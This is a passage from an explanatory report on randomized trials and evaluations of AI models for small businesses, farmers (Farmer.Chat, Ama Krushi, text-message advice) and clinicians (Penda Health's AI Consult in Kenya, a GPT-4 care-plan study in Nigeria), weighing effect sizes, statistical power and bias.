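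The Kenyan result is much more reliable than that. Otis and colleagues registered the split by earlier performance before they saw any results, and they stratified the randomization by performance so that each half had similar numbers of owners with and without the assistant. They registered only two other splits, by gender and by previous use of ChatGPT, and found no difference in the assistant's effect in either. Testing three splits gives about a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm. After the researchers corrected for this, a difference in effect as large as the one between stronger and weaker owners would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time.

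The size of the gap is less certain. It was 0.27 SD in the working paper, 0.23 SD (interval 0.02 to 0.42) in the most conservative check there, and a little over 0.20 SD in the published article. It was weakest when the researchers converted the index to a scale similar to a logarithm, which gives more weight to differences among very small businesses. They argue that this scale is unsuitable because it exaggerates differences between earnings close to zero. They may be right, but the estimate depends on the choice of scale, so it needs to be confirmed in a second trial.

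The harm to weaker owners is better established than the gain to stronger ones. The interval for the weaker half excludes zero, even after a correction for multiple tests. The interval for the stronger half includes zero, which is why the published article reports the 15 percent gain more cautiously. All the figures come from what owners told surveyors over two months. The trial measured money, so it would have missed other kinds of harm, such as new debts or stress.

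Before the trial, the researchers told owners that the assistant could be wrong and that they should think carefully about which advice to use. They also taught owners to describe their business in detail. These steps did not prevent the losses. The warning may have helped somewhat, which the trial could not measure because it had no group without the warning, but a service that relies on a disclaimer to protect its weakest customers is taking a risk. A newer model would probably ask better questions about an owner's costs before suggesting a discount, but the owner would still have to decide what to do.

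### How Farmer.Chat answers a question

Farmers face the same problem of choice, and have to wait until harvest to learn whether they chose well. Governments employ extension agents to visit farmers and pass on agricultural research, but there are far too few of them. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) reports that Kenya has about one agent for every 5,000 farmers, while the recommended ratio is one for every 400. In India, government agents reach about 10 percent of farm households.

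Digital Green, a non-profit organisation that used to spread farming advice by video, built an assistant to help fill this gap. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, describe how it worked in its first year. (Digital Green now writes the name as FarmerChat.) An answer took about nine seconds and went through five steps:

1. The farmer types a question or records it, on a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Software turns speech into text and translates the text into English. The developers found that this gave better answers than having the model work directly in the farmer's language.
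2. A language model works out what she wants to know, rewrites the question in the light of the earlier conversation, and splits it into smaller questions if necessary.
3. Software searches a store of vetted documents for passages close in meaning to the question. The store holds research papers, government guidelines, training manuals and transcripts of farming videos. Another model, GPT-4 at the time, ranks the passages by relevance.
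4. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, writes an answer from the best passages, taking account of the farmer's crop, location and weather.
5. Translation software puts the answer into her language, and she can have it read aloud.

The technique in steps 3 and 4 is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model draws on documents that experts have approved instead of on its training data, and the assistant can decline to answer when the documents contain nothing relevant. However, errors in earlier steps still affect the answer. If the speech software gets the name of a pest wrong, the search will return good advice about the wrong pest. Singh and colleagues found that translation worked poorly for local dialects, and in one case the assistant confused two plant diseases, bacterial blight and coffee late blight. Some questions were also hard to interpret in any language, such as one that read only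 "Coffee spraying".

Five other farm assistants, in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, work in much the same way. They all combine a voice or text interface with a language model, a store of farming documents, and data on weather, soil and markets (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026, *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*).

### What the usage and accuracy figures mean

Farmer.Chat started in Kenya in October 2023, and about a year later its 8,805 users there had sent some 225,500 queries, an average of about 26 each. Use was uneven, with 35 percent of users sending nearly 80 percent of the queries, or about 59 each, while the rest sent about eight each. In February 2024 the developers added suggested follow-up questions that a user could send with a single tap. At peak times these accounted for more than 45 percent of interactions, so some of the queries were not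 questions that farmers had thought of themselves.

The number of users could understate the reach, though, because some were extension agents and others were "lead farmers", who each support 15 to 30 neighbours. One lead farmer, aged 52, said that he used to phone extension officers who did not answer, and that Farmer.Chat had solved the problem. Digital Green has since expanded quickly, and Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports more than a million users. Such counts, like the millions of queries that government farm chatbots receive, show that people want advice, but they do not measure whether anyone farmed differently afterwards.

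Farmer.Chat answered about 75 percent of questions. Two thirds of the failures, or roughly one in six of all questions, occurred because the documents did not cover the subject, which Digital Green could fix by adding material. Most of the other unanswered questions had nothing to do with farming.

To assess accuracy, Singh and colleagues had a language model break each answer into separate statements and score it on two measures. Faithfulness, the extent to which the statements agree with the passages the software retrieved, was high in nearly 80 percent of cases and low in about 10 percent. Relevance, the extent to which the answer addresses the question, was high in 67 percent and low in 18 percent. The researchers report that such scores agreed closely with human ratings in a check of 1,000 queries.

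A high faithfulness score means that the assistant repeated its documents accurately, but its answers can still be wrong if the documents are out of date or written for a different soil. In the Rwandan medical test, senior doctors judged whether each answer was right and suited to local conditions. Farm advice needs the same kind of test, marked by agronomists who know the district. Collis and colleagues have published sets of questions with approved answers that should make such tests easier.

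In two rounds of telephone surveys by Singh and colleagues, most of the Farmer.Chat users questioned were satisfied or very satisfied. Collis and colleagues also found high satisfaction among 800 farmers who used the five assistants in Kenya and Bihar. But Singh and colleagues surveyed only people who had asked a question in the past month, and for some focus groups they chose people who sent at least two queries a week, so they mostly missed farmers who had tried the assistant and given up. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to results. The Turkish pupils, for example, overestimated how much a chatbot had taught them. One Kenyan lead farmer said that Farmer.Chat had given her a solution when her cow had lumpy skin disease, and had saved her the vet's fee. Most cattle survive that disease, so it is unclear whether the advice helped.

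Some farmers tested the advice on a small part of their land before using it more widely or passing it on. This is a sensible way to choose among suggestions, and they lose little if the advice is wrong.

Even correct advice may be impossible to follow. Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize and learns, correctly, that fall armyworm is eating it, but cannot afford the recommended spray. Rural 21 mentions a similar problem among users of FarmerChat, who sometimes cannot get the inputs it recommends. An assistant that knows local prices and stocks could suggest something cheaper, though for some farmers the cheapest treatment will still cost too much.

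### What earlier phone advice achieved

Organisations were sending advice to farmers' phones long before language models, and researchers have tested some of these services on a larger scale than any AI assistant so far. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combines six experiments, run between 2015 and 2019, with more than 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. Three organisations sent text messages recommending inputs suited to local soils, mainly agricultural lime, which makes acid soil less acid. Few farmers used lime, and in the Kenyan samples only 7 to 12 percent had ever tried it.

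The researchers measured what farmers bought, using sellers' records or discount coupons redeemed in shops. The messages raised the odds of following a recommendation by a factor of 1.22 (interval 1.16 to 1.29). The gain was about 2 percentage points, so if 10 percent of farmers would buy lime anyway, about 12 percent would buy it after the messages.

This effect is small, but texts are cheap. In 2020 some Kenyan services charged less than a third of a US cent per message. At that price, sending each farmer ten messages in a season would cost under three cents per farmer. With 2 extra buyers in every 100 farmers, the messages would cost under $1.50 per extra buyer. Staff and software would add to that, but they cost little per farmer in a very large programme.

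Small effects are also hard to detect. A trial needs about 3,800 farmers in each group to reliably detect a rise from 10 to 12 percent, and more if it randomizes whole villages. Only some of the six experiments found a significant effect, but Fabregas and colleagues found that the results were consistent with roughly the same small effect everywhere, and that the differences between experiments could be mostly chance.

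In the trials of text messages to farmers, messages that mentioned local soil data did no better than simple ones, nor did messages that drew on psychology, such as comparisons with neighbours. In one experiment a field officer also telephoned some of the farmers, which had no measurable additional effect. Repeating the messages helped a little, but the effect faded after one season unless the organisation sent them again. The texts apparently worked partly as well-timed reminders. If so, the detailed personal advice that a language model offers may add less than its developers hope, at least for a simple decision such as whether to buy lime. It could matter more for a problem that differs from farm to farm, such as a sick cow.

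The text services sent farmers advice about lime without being asked, but a farmer who has never heard of soil acidity will not ask an assistant how to treat it.

Fabregas and colleagues estimate that a large programme would return about $46 for every dollar spent. They did not collect data on yields, so they combined their purchase data with agronomists' estimates of how much the inputs raise maize yields. In Kenyan trial plots, lime has raised yields by 5 to 75 percent. An ordinary farmer's gain depends on her soil and on how much lime she spreads.

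Where researchers did measure yields, the results varied. Text messages to Kenyan sugar cane farmers raised yields in one trial and had no significant effect in another. Singh and colleagues, arguing for digital advice, mention an 8 percent rise in Kenyan sugar cane yields but leave out the trial that found no significant effect.

The best evidence that phone advice can improve a harvest comes from Odisha, in eastern India. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) studied Ama Krushi, a free service that the state government developed with the non-profit Precision Development. The service sent farmers a weekly voice message with timely local advice, such as to harvest early before heavy rain, and had a hotline where agronomists answered questions. It did not use generative AI. The researchers randomized the order in which 13,675 rice farmers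 received the service, then compared those who had it with those still waiting.

Cole and colleagues found that the service improved farmers' knowledge and practices, raised rice yields modestly and made crop loss much less likely, with the gains concentrated in areas hit by bad weather. *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, a Devex opinion column on the study's results, reports that the service reduced the chance of losing more than half the crop by 10 percent. It also reports that heavy rain flooded the fields of nearly a third of the farmers in the first year, and that harvests there were almost 10 percent higher with the service. If the other two thirds gained nothing that year, the average gain was about 3 percent.

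According to the column, the service cost $0.70 per farmer per year in 2021, when it reached 1.4 million people, and now costs $0.15 and reaches almost 7 million. In areas with too much rain, it returned $9 to $15 in farm profit for every dollar spent on the whole service. Two of the study's four researchers work for Precision Development, and the yield results rely on farmers' own reports. The finding that gains were concentrated in bad-weather areas came from further analysis, as did the Kenyan split between stronger and weaker businesses, so it deserves some of the same caution. The pattern is plausible, though, because advice about floods can help farmers only when it floods.

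### Trials of generative farm advisers

No randomized trial has yet shown an effect of a generative AI farm adviser on yield or income. As of early December 2026, the main trials are still running.

The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* credits Virtual Agronomist, an assistant used on more than 350,000 plots in seven African countries, with raising profits by up to 4.7 times and yields by 1.6 times. Such gains would far exceed the Odisha result, and without a randomized comparison they could reflect good rains, more motivated farmers or higher prices. Profits can rise without an assistant, as the Kenyan shopkeepers' did by more than a quarter in a few months. Stewart Collis of the Gates Foundation, one of the researchers behind the report on the five assistants, told Qian (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that AI could raise farmers'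 productivity by 15 percent and their income by up to 25 percent. These figures are his expectations and have not been measured. He also said that in some places about 60 percent of the farming population still use basic phones.

Three trials now under way should provide better evidence:

| | Kenya | Ethiopia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages | 600 | 317 | 240 |
| Households | 3,000 | about 2,600 | 1,680 |
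| Comparison | Farmers with and without Farmer.Chat | No training, training for extension agents, or training for agents who then sign up farmers | Four versions of an AI assistant and its introduction |
| Role of yield and income | Secondary outcomes | Productivity is a primary outcome | Yield and profit margin are primary outcomes |
| End date | March 2027 | January 2028 | December 2027 |

The Kenyan trial, in Nakuru County, is the most direct test. Abate and colleagues registered it in October 2025 (*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*). In half the villages, staff help farmers install Farmer.Chat and advise them on how to ask questions. In half the villages of each group, people also watch a short video about a local farmer, meant to raise their ambitions, so the trial can test whether Farmer.Chat and the video work better together. It covers two farming seasons, which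 reduces the risk that one unusual year decides the result.

The trial's primary outcomes are farmers' use of advice, their knowledge and practices, and their sense of control over decisions. Yield, income and food security are secondary outcomes. Most of the researchers work at the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), which is also helping Digital Green test and improve the product, so the trial is not fully independent of the developer.

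If the app changes farming practices only as much as text messages do, the trial will probably find no significant effect, though an app on a farmer's own phone might well do more. With 1,500 households in each half, the smallest rise the trial could reliably detect is about 3 percentage points in a practice that 10 percent of farmers already follow, or somewhat more after allowing for similarities within villages.

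*Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of whether FarmerChat works better through extension agents alone or through agents and farmers together. The trial assigns villages in the Oromia region to three groups. In one group extension agents learn to use FarmerChat, in another they also sign up farmers who have phones, and a control group gets neither. If training agents alone is enough, advice could reach farmers without smartphones.

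The smallest effect on annual farm revenue that the Ethiopian researchers expect to detect is about 21 percent of the starting average. That is around twice the gain in harvest that Ama Krushi produced in flooded areas of Odisha, and perhaps six times its average gain that year. If FarmerChat raised revenue by 10 percent, a very good return for a free app, the trial would probably not find a statistically significant effect. The researchers expect to detect smaller changes in practices, such as 3.5 percentage points in fertilizer use. That figure looks too optimistic, because they also give the threshold as 0.17 standard deviations, which is about 8 percentage points for a practice that 45 percent of households already follow.

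The trials will rely heavily on household surveys, which may overstate effects. Fabregas and colleagues found larger effects in what farmers said about lime than in shops' sales records. In one project, farmers whose answers did not match the sales records were more likely to name a seller who had not stocked lime. Satellite estimates of yield, or sales records like those in the text-message experiments, would be a useful check on the surveys.

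The Nigerian trial cannot show whether AI advice is better than none, because every farmer has access to an AI assistant. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, are testing how the assistant should describe risk to maize farmers in northern Nigeria. In the control villages, it recommends a fertilizer package and gives a single estimate of the return. In the other villages, it also explains how the return could vary with rainfall and prices. Some farmers in those other villages watch a video about risk, and others play an investment game in which they choose how much fertilizer to buy, see the season's outcome, and learn to ask the assistant how likely a loss is.

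Fertilizer that is profitable on average can still ruin a farmer who borrows to buy it and then has a dry year, and she can't see that risk from a single estimate of the return. The Kenyan shopkeepers faced a similar problem. If farmers who learn about the risk invest more wisely and earn more, designers of business assistants could try explaining the risks of discounts and new products in the same way.

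## Decision support for clinicians in Kenya

A clinical officer is medically trained and examines the patient herself, so an AI assistant can leave the decision to her and only comment on it, whereas a farmer with a sick cow has to judge the assistant's advice alone. Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu County, has built an assistant of this kind, AI Consult, into its electronic medical record. Researchers compared clinicians with and without it in two studies in 2025. In both, expert reviewers judged the records to be better when clinicians had AI Consult, but neither study found a statistically significant difference in patients' health.

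### How AI Consult works

AI Consult runs automatically as the clinical officer types her usual record of the visit. Each time she leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines), the software sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers, to GPT-4o. The instructions sent with the record cover conditions at Penda, relevant treatment guidelines, and examples of what deserves each level of alert (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Within about three seconds the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

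Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can click or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change anything. If she changes the record, the model checks it again. She can also copy parts of the model's suggestions into her notes.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case seen by Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi. A four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, and she took it for a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent him home. She says the tool's advice is useful about half the time and seldom wrong.

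Penda spent months adjusting the timing and number of alerts. It considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, and clinicians who see a lot of alerts start to ignore them. Penda relaxed that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs such as temperature and pulse.

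### The version that had to be asked

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, worked more like a chatbot. Clinicians clicked a button and chose a type of feedback, such as a short summary or a treatment plan. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians used it in 21.7 percent of 258,106 visits over eight months. Use rose from 4 percent to 47 percent over that period and eventually reached about 60 percent, according to Korom and colleagues.

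Interviews with 42 staff members suggest why use was low. Some clinicians feared at first that the software would replace them. Slow connections delayed replies, and some suggestions were unsuitable for Kenya, such as drugs that were not sold there. Above all, clinicians tended to skip AI Consult when a case looked familiar and save it for complicated ones. This is reasonable from the clinician's point of view, but an assistant she has to ask cannot catch a mistake she does not suspect.

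In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from the summer of 2024 in which a clinician had requested the AI's longest kind of feedback. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of these visits. The reviewers had safety concerns about the original notes in 547 visits, and the advice led to a change that removed or reduced the risk in only 118 of those (22 percent).

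The reviewers also found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians' final notes fully or partly reflected it in 67 of them (58 percent). The researchers conclude that clinicians were more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, but this comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians. An audit of the most serious cases found that in most of them the model had failed to object to something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. Clinicians who then left their notes unchanged were counted as adopting harmful advice, though ignoring good advice also leaves the notes unchanged. The rates for harmful and helpful advice may therefore both largely reflect a habit of leaving notes as they are.

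### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the records

Penda rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, it gave the new version to half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. After some staff left, 57 clinicians had AI Consult and 49 did not. The study covers 39,849 visits. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

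Korom and colleagues took a random sample of 5,666 visits and showed the records to 108 physicians selected by OpenAI, 29 of them from Kenya. Each physician saw the patient's age, sex and vital signs, the notes, the test results, the diagnosis and the treatment plan, but not whether the clinician had AI Consult. The physicians rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with AI Consult.

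| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% lower | 32% lower |
| Tests | 14% lower | 10% lower |
| Diagnosis | 6% lower | 16% lower |
| Treatment | 4% lower | 13% lower |

The study's headline results, 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, come from the later period. Neither reduction was statistically significant in the first month.

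Errors were common both with and without AI Consult, which the relative reductions do not show. The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57 percent of visits without AI Consult and 49 percent with it, and a diagnostic error in about 35 and 29 percent, respectively. The definition of a treatment error was broad enough to include a missing follow-up plan, so these rates do not mean that half of Penda's patients got the wrong medicine.

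The effect may have been larger after the first month because clinicians began resolving more of the red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and ran the model silently for clinicians without AI Consult to get a comparable figure. At first the share was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so clinicians with AI Consult were often not seeing the red alerts or not acting on them. Penda then sped up the software, appointed a colleague at each clinic to promote it, coached individuals, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The unresolved share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40 percent among the others. Growing familiarity with the tool may have contributed, but the change in the weeks after coaching began was large.

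The share of visits with a red alert on the model's first check also fell from 45 to 35 percent with AI Consult, while it stayed between 45 and 50 percent without it. Clinicians using the tool may have become better at their jobs, or they may have learned what to write in a record to avoid alerts. These explanations are hard to separate, because a clinician who starts recording a child's temperature to avoid an alert may also start measuring it.

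The same question arises about the error rates. The physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Such disagreement is unlikely to have produced the result, because the physicians did not know who had AI Consult, and random errors in marking tend to hide a difference. A systematic difference in the records is a bigger concern. By the end, notes written with AI Consult had a median of 600 characters and the others 490, so the physicians had more evidence of good care to find. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, mark the records, it found 22 percent fewer treatment errors, a larger reduction than the physicians found. That would be expected if clinicians had partly learned to satisfy a similar model. (In a Nigerian study, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*,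 had physicians at the clinic assess the care plans.)

Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those whose clinician had AI Consult, 3.8 percent were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39 percent of patients answered. Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Of the patients who had received unsuitable medicines, 7.9 percent sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those whose medicines were all suitable, perhaps because the first group had been given the drugs they wanted.

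The study attracted wide attention, including an article in *Time*. Okumu (2026), a surgeon in Nairobi, warned against celebrating too early in *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Three months later, the results of a more independent trial appeared.

### The 2026 trial

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025 in all 16 Penda clinics, with the same version of AI Consult and 103 clinical officers. The Gates Foundation funded it, and researchers from a Kenyan medical research programme and British universities led the analysis. The trial was not completely independent of the developers, because two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis.

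This time the main outcome measured how patients fared. Research assistants who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and lost contact with about 1 percent of them. For each reported problem, two Kenyan family physicians from a panel of six independently judged whether it was a treatment failure, without seeing the model's advice.

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult (2.2 percent) than without it (2.0 percent), but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favoured AI Consult, though not significantly. This made news of the trial confusing. The University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gives the raw percentages, while NPR reports a 23 percent decrease.

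### How adjustment can reverse a result

An invented example with two clinics shows how both figures can be correct. Clinic A treats sicker patients than Clinic B, and an assistant reduces failures at both.

| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 failures in 800 patients (3%) | 8 in 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 1 in 200 (0.5%) | 8 in 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 25 in 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 in 1,000 (1.6%) |

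The assistant looks harmful in the bottom row only because most of the patients treated with it went to Clinic A. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

Penda's patients were about as unevenly split between clinicians with and without AI Consult. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. At Kawangware, 329 saw a clinician with it and 24 saw one without it. The trial randomized 103 clinicians, but each clinic had at most a handful, so randomization did not guarantee an even split within clinics.

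The adjusted figure is more trustworthy, because AI Consult could not have influenced which clinic a patient went to. But the adjustment depends on knowing which clinics had high failure rates, and the statistical model had little information about this because the trial had only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic and two per clinician. Two other analyses gave similar odds ratios, 0.72 and 0.76, which were also not statistically significant. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

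### Notes, prescriptions and costs

In the notes that the family physicians reviewed, treatment plans and completeness improved about as much as diagnoses did (odds ratios 1.71 and 1.68).

Few of the clinicians' countable decisions changed when they had AI Consult, although one would expect some to change if they were diagnosing and planning better. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, 76 percent received antibiotics with AI Consult and 79 percent without it. Reviewers considered the decision about antibiotics correct for 42 percent of these patients with AI Consult and 46 percent without it. There was no clear difference in prescribing for malaria, or in diagnosing and treating high blood pressure or malnutrition. Clinicians with AI Consult classified slightly fewer patients as being at risk of diabetes, possibly because the model had identified some of them as already diabetic.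 In both groups, only 5 to 6 percent of the patients at risk were tested for diabetes.

Most of these comparisons involve small numbers. Only 315 patients had a fever high enough to be included in the antibiotic figures. The odds ratio for correct antibiotic use has an interval of about 0.5 to 1.5, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed.

Spending on antibiotics fell by an average of $0.15 per patient after adjustment (interval $0.04 to $0.25), from a base of $3.85. Since prescribing rates were similar, clinicians may have chosen cheaper drugs. The saving was nearly four times the $0.04 per patient that the language model cost, but that cost excludes engineering, training and supervision. The researchers did the spending analysis after the trial and did not correct for the number of drug categories they examined. Penda pays for the model, while the saving normally goes to the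 patient or insurer who pays for the medicines.

AI Consult did not noticeably slow clinicians down. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied. In the earlier study, clinicians with AI Consult had taken about 16 minutes and those without it 13.

### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts, which clinicians had to acknowledge. It rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The advice was therefore of high quality, roughly as the laboratory tests had predicted.

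Clinicians followed 195 of the alerts in full and 573 in part, and did not follow 232. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Agweyu and colleagues show the breakdown by response in a diagram, which is more informative than the totals.

| Clinician's response | Number of alerts | Response justified, according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Followed in full | 195 | 180 (92%) |
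| Followed in part | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The panel nearly always thought that the clinician should have followed the alert completely. It usually judged clinicians' choices unjustified even when they had followed most of the alert, so the figure of 716 makes clinicians look more careless than they were. More than three quarters of the alerts led to at least some change.

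The panel also worked from written records afterwards. A clinician may have known that the patient could not afford the suggested test, or had already refused it, without recording this. Clinicians in the 2025 study gave examples of alerts that did not fit the patient. One said that AI Consult flagged injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting up oral medicine. Njeri's estimate that the advice helps about half the time is also far below the panel's 92 percent. But her estimate includes yellow alerts, and advice can be appropriate without being useful to someone who already knows it.

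Even if reviewers were too strict in half of the 716 cases, clinicians would still have mishandled more than a third of the most serious alerts. A better model could do little about this, since the advice was already mostly sound. In the 2025 study, coaching and feedback halved the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. The trial added no incentives or enforcement to get clinicians to use the advice, because the researchers wanted to see what would happen in routine care.

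### Why the patients' results barely differed

Treatment failures were too rare to leave much room for improvement, partly because many illnesses in primary care clear up by themselves, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's announcement. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency care when they arrived. It was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2 percent to 1 percent. If we guess that half of all failures are beyond any clinician's control, AI Consult would have had to prevent all the others to halve the failures.

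The 2025 study gave little reason to expect that treatment failures would halve. If they fell in proportion to diagnostic and treatment errors, by about 15 percent, the failure rate would drop from 2.0 to 1.7 percent, or three fewer failures per 1,000 patients. This drop is well within the trial's interval, so the two studies are compatible. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

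Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that care at Penda was already good. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, and between 2019 and 2020 it introduced an earlier reminder system without a language model, as part of a wider effort that raised adherence to treatment guidelines from 40 to over 90 percent. This explanation is only partly convincing, because reviewers in 2025 found treatment errors in about half of visits, and in the trial fewer than half of the antibiotic decisions for feverish patients were correct. However, most of the poor decisions apparently did not make patients noticeably worse within two weeks.

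Longer follow-up might show benefits that the trial missed. If Njeri had sent the baby with the heart defect home, he might well have seemed recovered from his cold on day 14, and the trial would have recorded no failure. Untreated high blood pressure takes years to cause harm. But AI Consult could prevent such harm only if clinicians who had it found or treated more chronic disease, and the trial showed no sign of this for high blood pressure or diabetes. Rare finds like the baby's heart defect could still matter a great deal to a few families without showing up in any average.

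The control group may also have performed better than usual because of AI Consult. The trial began four days after the 2025 rollout ended, in largely the same clinics. Unless the new randomization reproduced the old groups, about half of the control clinicians had probably just spent eleven weeks using the assistant, and they may have kept habits they learned from it. Control clinicians could also discuss its advice with colleagues in the same clinic who had access. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of introducing AI Consult in a clinic that had never used it.

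AI Consult may also have no benefit for patients. Clinicians can copy its suggestions, so they may write better records while treating patients much as before. The unchanged antibiotic prescribing fits this explanation. The lower spending on antibiotics and the adjusted odds ratio are weak evidence against it.

The most plausible explanation is that there were few preventable failures, clinicians only partly followed the advice, and a small benefit went undetected. A manager at Penda could reasonably keep AI Consult on that basis, because it is cheap and reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial to it. The case is weaker for a health ministry that would first have to pay for computers and electronic records in its clinics.

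Mateen hopes to bring AI Consult to other health systems. Clinics with more untreated illness and less supervision would have more failures for it to prevent. But AI Consult can only check what clinicians type while the patient is still there. Even at Penda, which had used electronic records since 2017, some clinicians had to be coached to stop writing up visits afterwards. A clinic without a laboratory or a reliable supply of medicines could also do less with a correct alert.

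## Care plans in Nigeria, judged twice

The Kenyan studies left open whether clinicians with an assistant treat patients better or only write better notes. Abaluck and colleagues tested this more directly in Kano, in northern Nigeria. Health workers planned each patient's care twice, before and after a model commented on their plan. Physicians who had examined the patients then rated both plans, and outside doctors rated some of the plans from the written record. The outside doctors saw a clear improvement, while the physicians who had examined the patients saw almost none.

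### One patient, two plans

The study ran from 30 January to 26 May 2025 in two private clinics, with 21 community health extension workers. The workers' three-year diploma focuses on outreach, basic care, maternal health and referral, but in understaffed public clinics they often do a doctor's job. The model was GPT-4, according to the *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025).

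Each patient went through the same steps:

1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan with a provisional diagnosis, tests and medicines. The plan could make a medicine depend on a test result. She told the patient nothing about it.
2. Software sent her notes to GPT-4, with instructions to act as a supervising physician and give short advice suited to the clinic. In the paper's example, the patient had a painful leg and a blood pressure of 163/107, and the health worker had chosen naproxen, a painkiller. The model advised her to recheck the blood pressure, inspect the joint, and think again about naproxen, which can raise blood pressure.
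3. The health worker wrote a second plan. The researchers had trained her to treat the advice as possibly wrong and to adopt only what she agreed with.
4. A physician examined the patient independently, ordered any tests, and provided the actual treatment.
5. Research staff offered extra tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. They kept the results back until after the patient had left, so that these would not influence the physician's decisions.
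6. That evening or the next day, the physician looked at all the results, updated his or her own plan, and rated the health worker's two plans. They carried the labels A and B at random, and the physician rated A before seeing B.

Physicians rated the harm a care plan might do by estimating how much healthy time the patient would lose by following it instead of the physician's own plan. The researchers gave them reference points from the analysis plan written before the study, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025). An adult who takes an unnecessary malaria drug for a cold loses about 20 minutes of healthy life. A patient loses nine weeks if uncomplicated malaria goes untreated, and 23 years if septic shock is not treated with the right antibiotics.

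Every health worker received the model's advice on every patient, and the study randomized only the order in which physicians saw the plans. Comparing two plans for the same patient prevents sicker patients from ending up mostly on one side, as they may have done in the Kenyan trial. But nobody revised a plan without advice, so some of any improvement could come from taking a second look. Health workers who knew that advice was coming may also have taken less care over the first plan. Both effects would make the model look better than it was. If health workers learned from the advice over the weeks, their first plans would have improved, which would make the model look worse than it was.

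The model never affected anyone's treatment, so the study can't show whether patients would have recovered faster. It measures how good the plans were, using doctors' judgments and laboratory tests.

For the first 169 patients, a software fault meant that the physicians always saw the unassisted plan first. The researchers fixed the fault on 25 February and used all 660 patients only for comparisons that did not depend on the physicians' opinions. For the ratings they used the 491 later patients, and the published results cover 450 of these. The order mattered because physicians were 2.7 percentage points more likely to find an error in whichever plan they saw first, which is three times the improvement they credited to the model.

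### Satisfied health workers, unimpressed physicians

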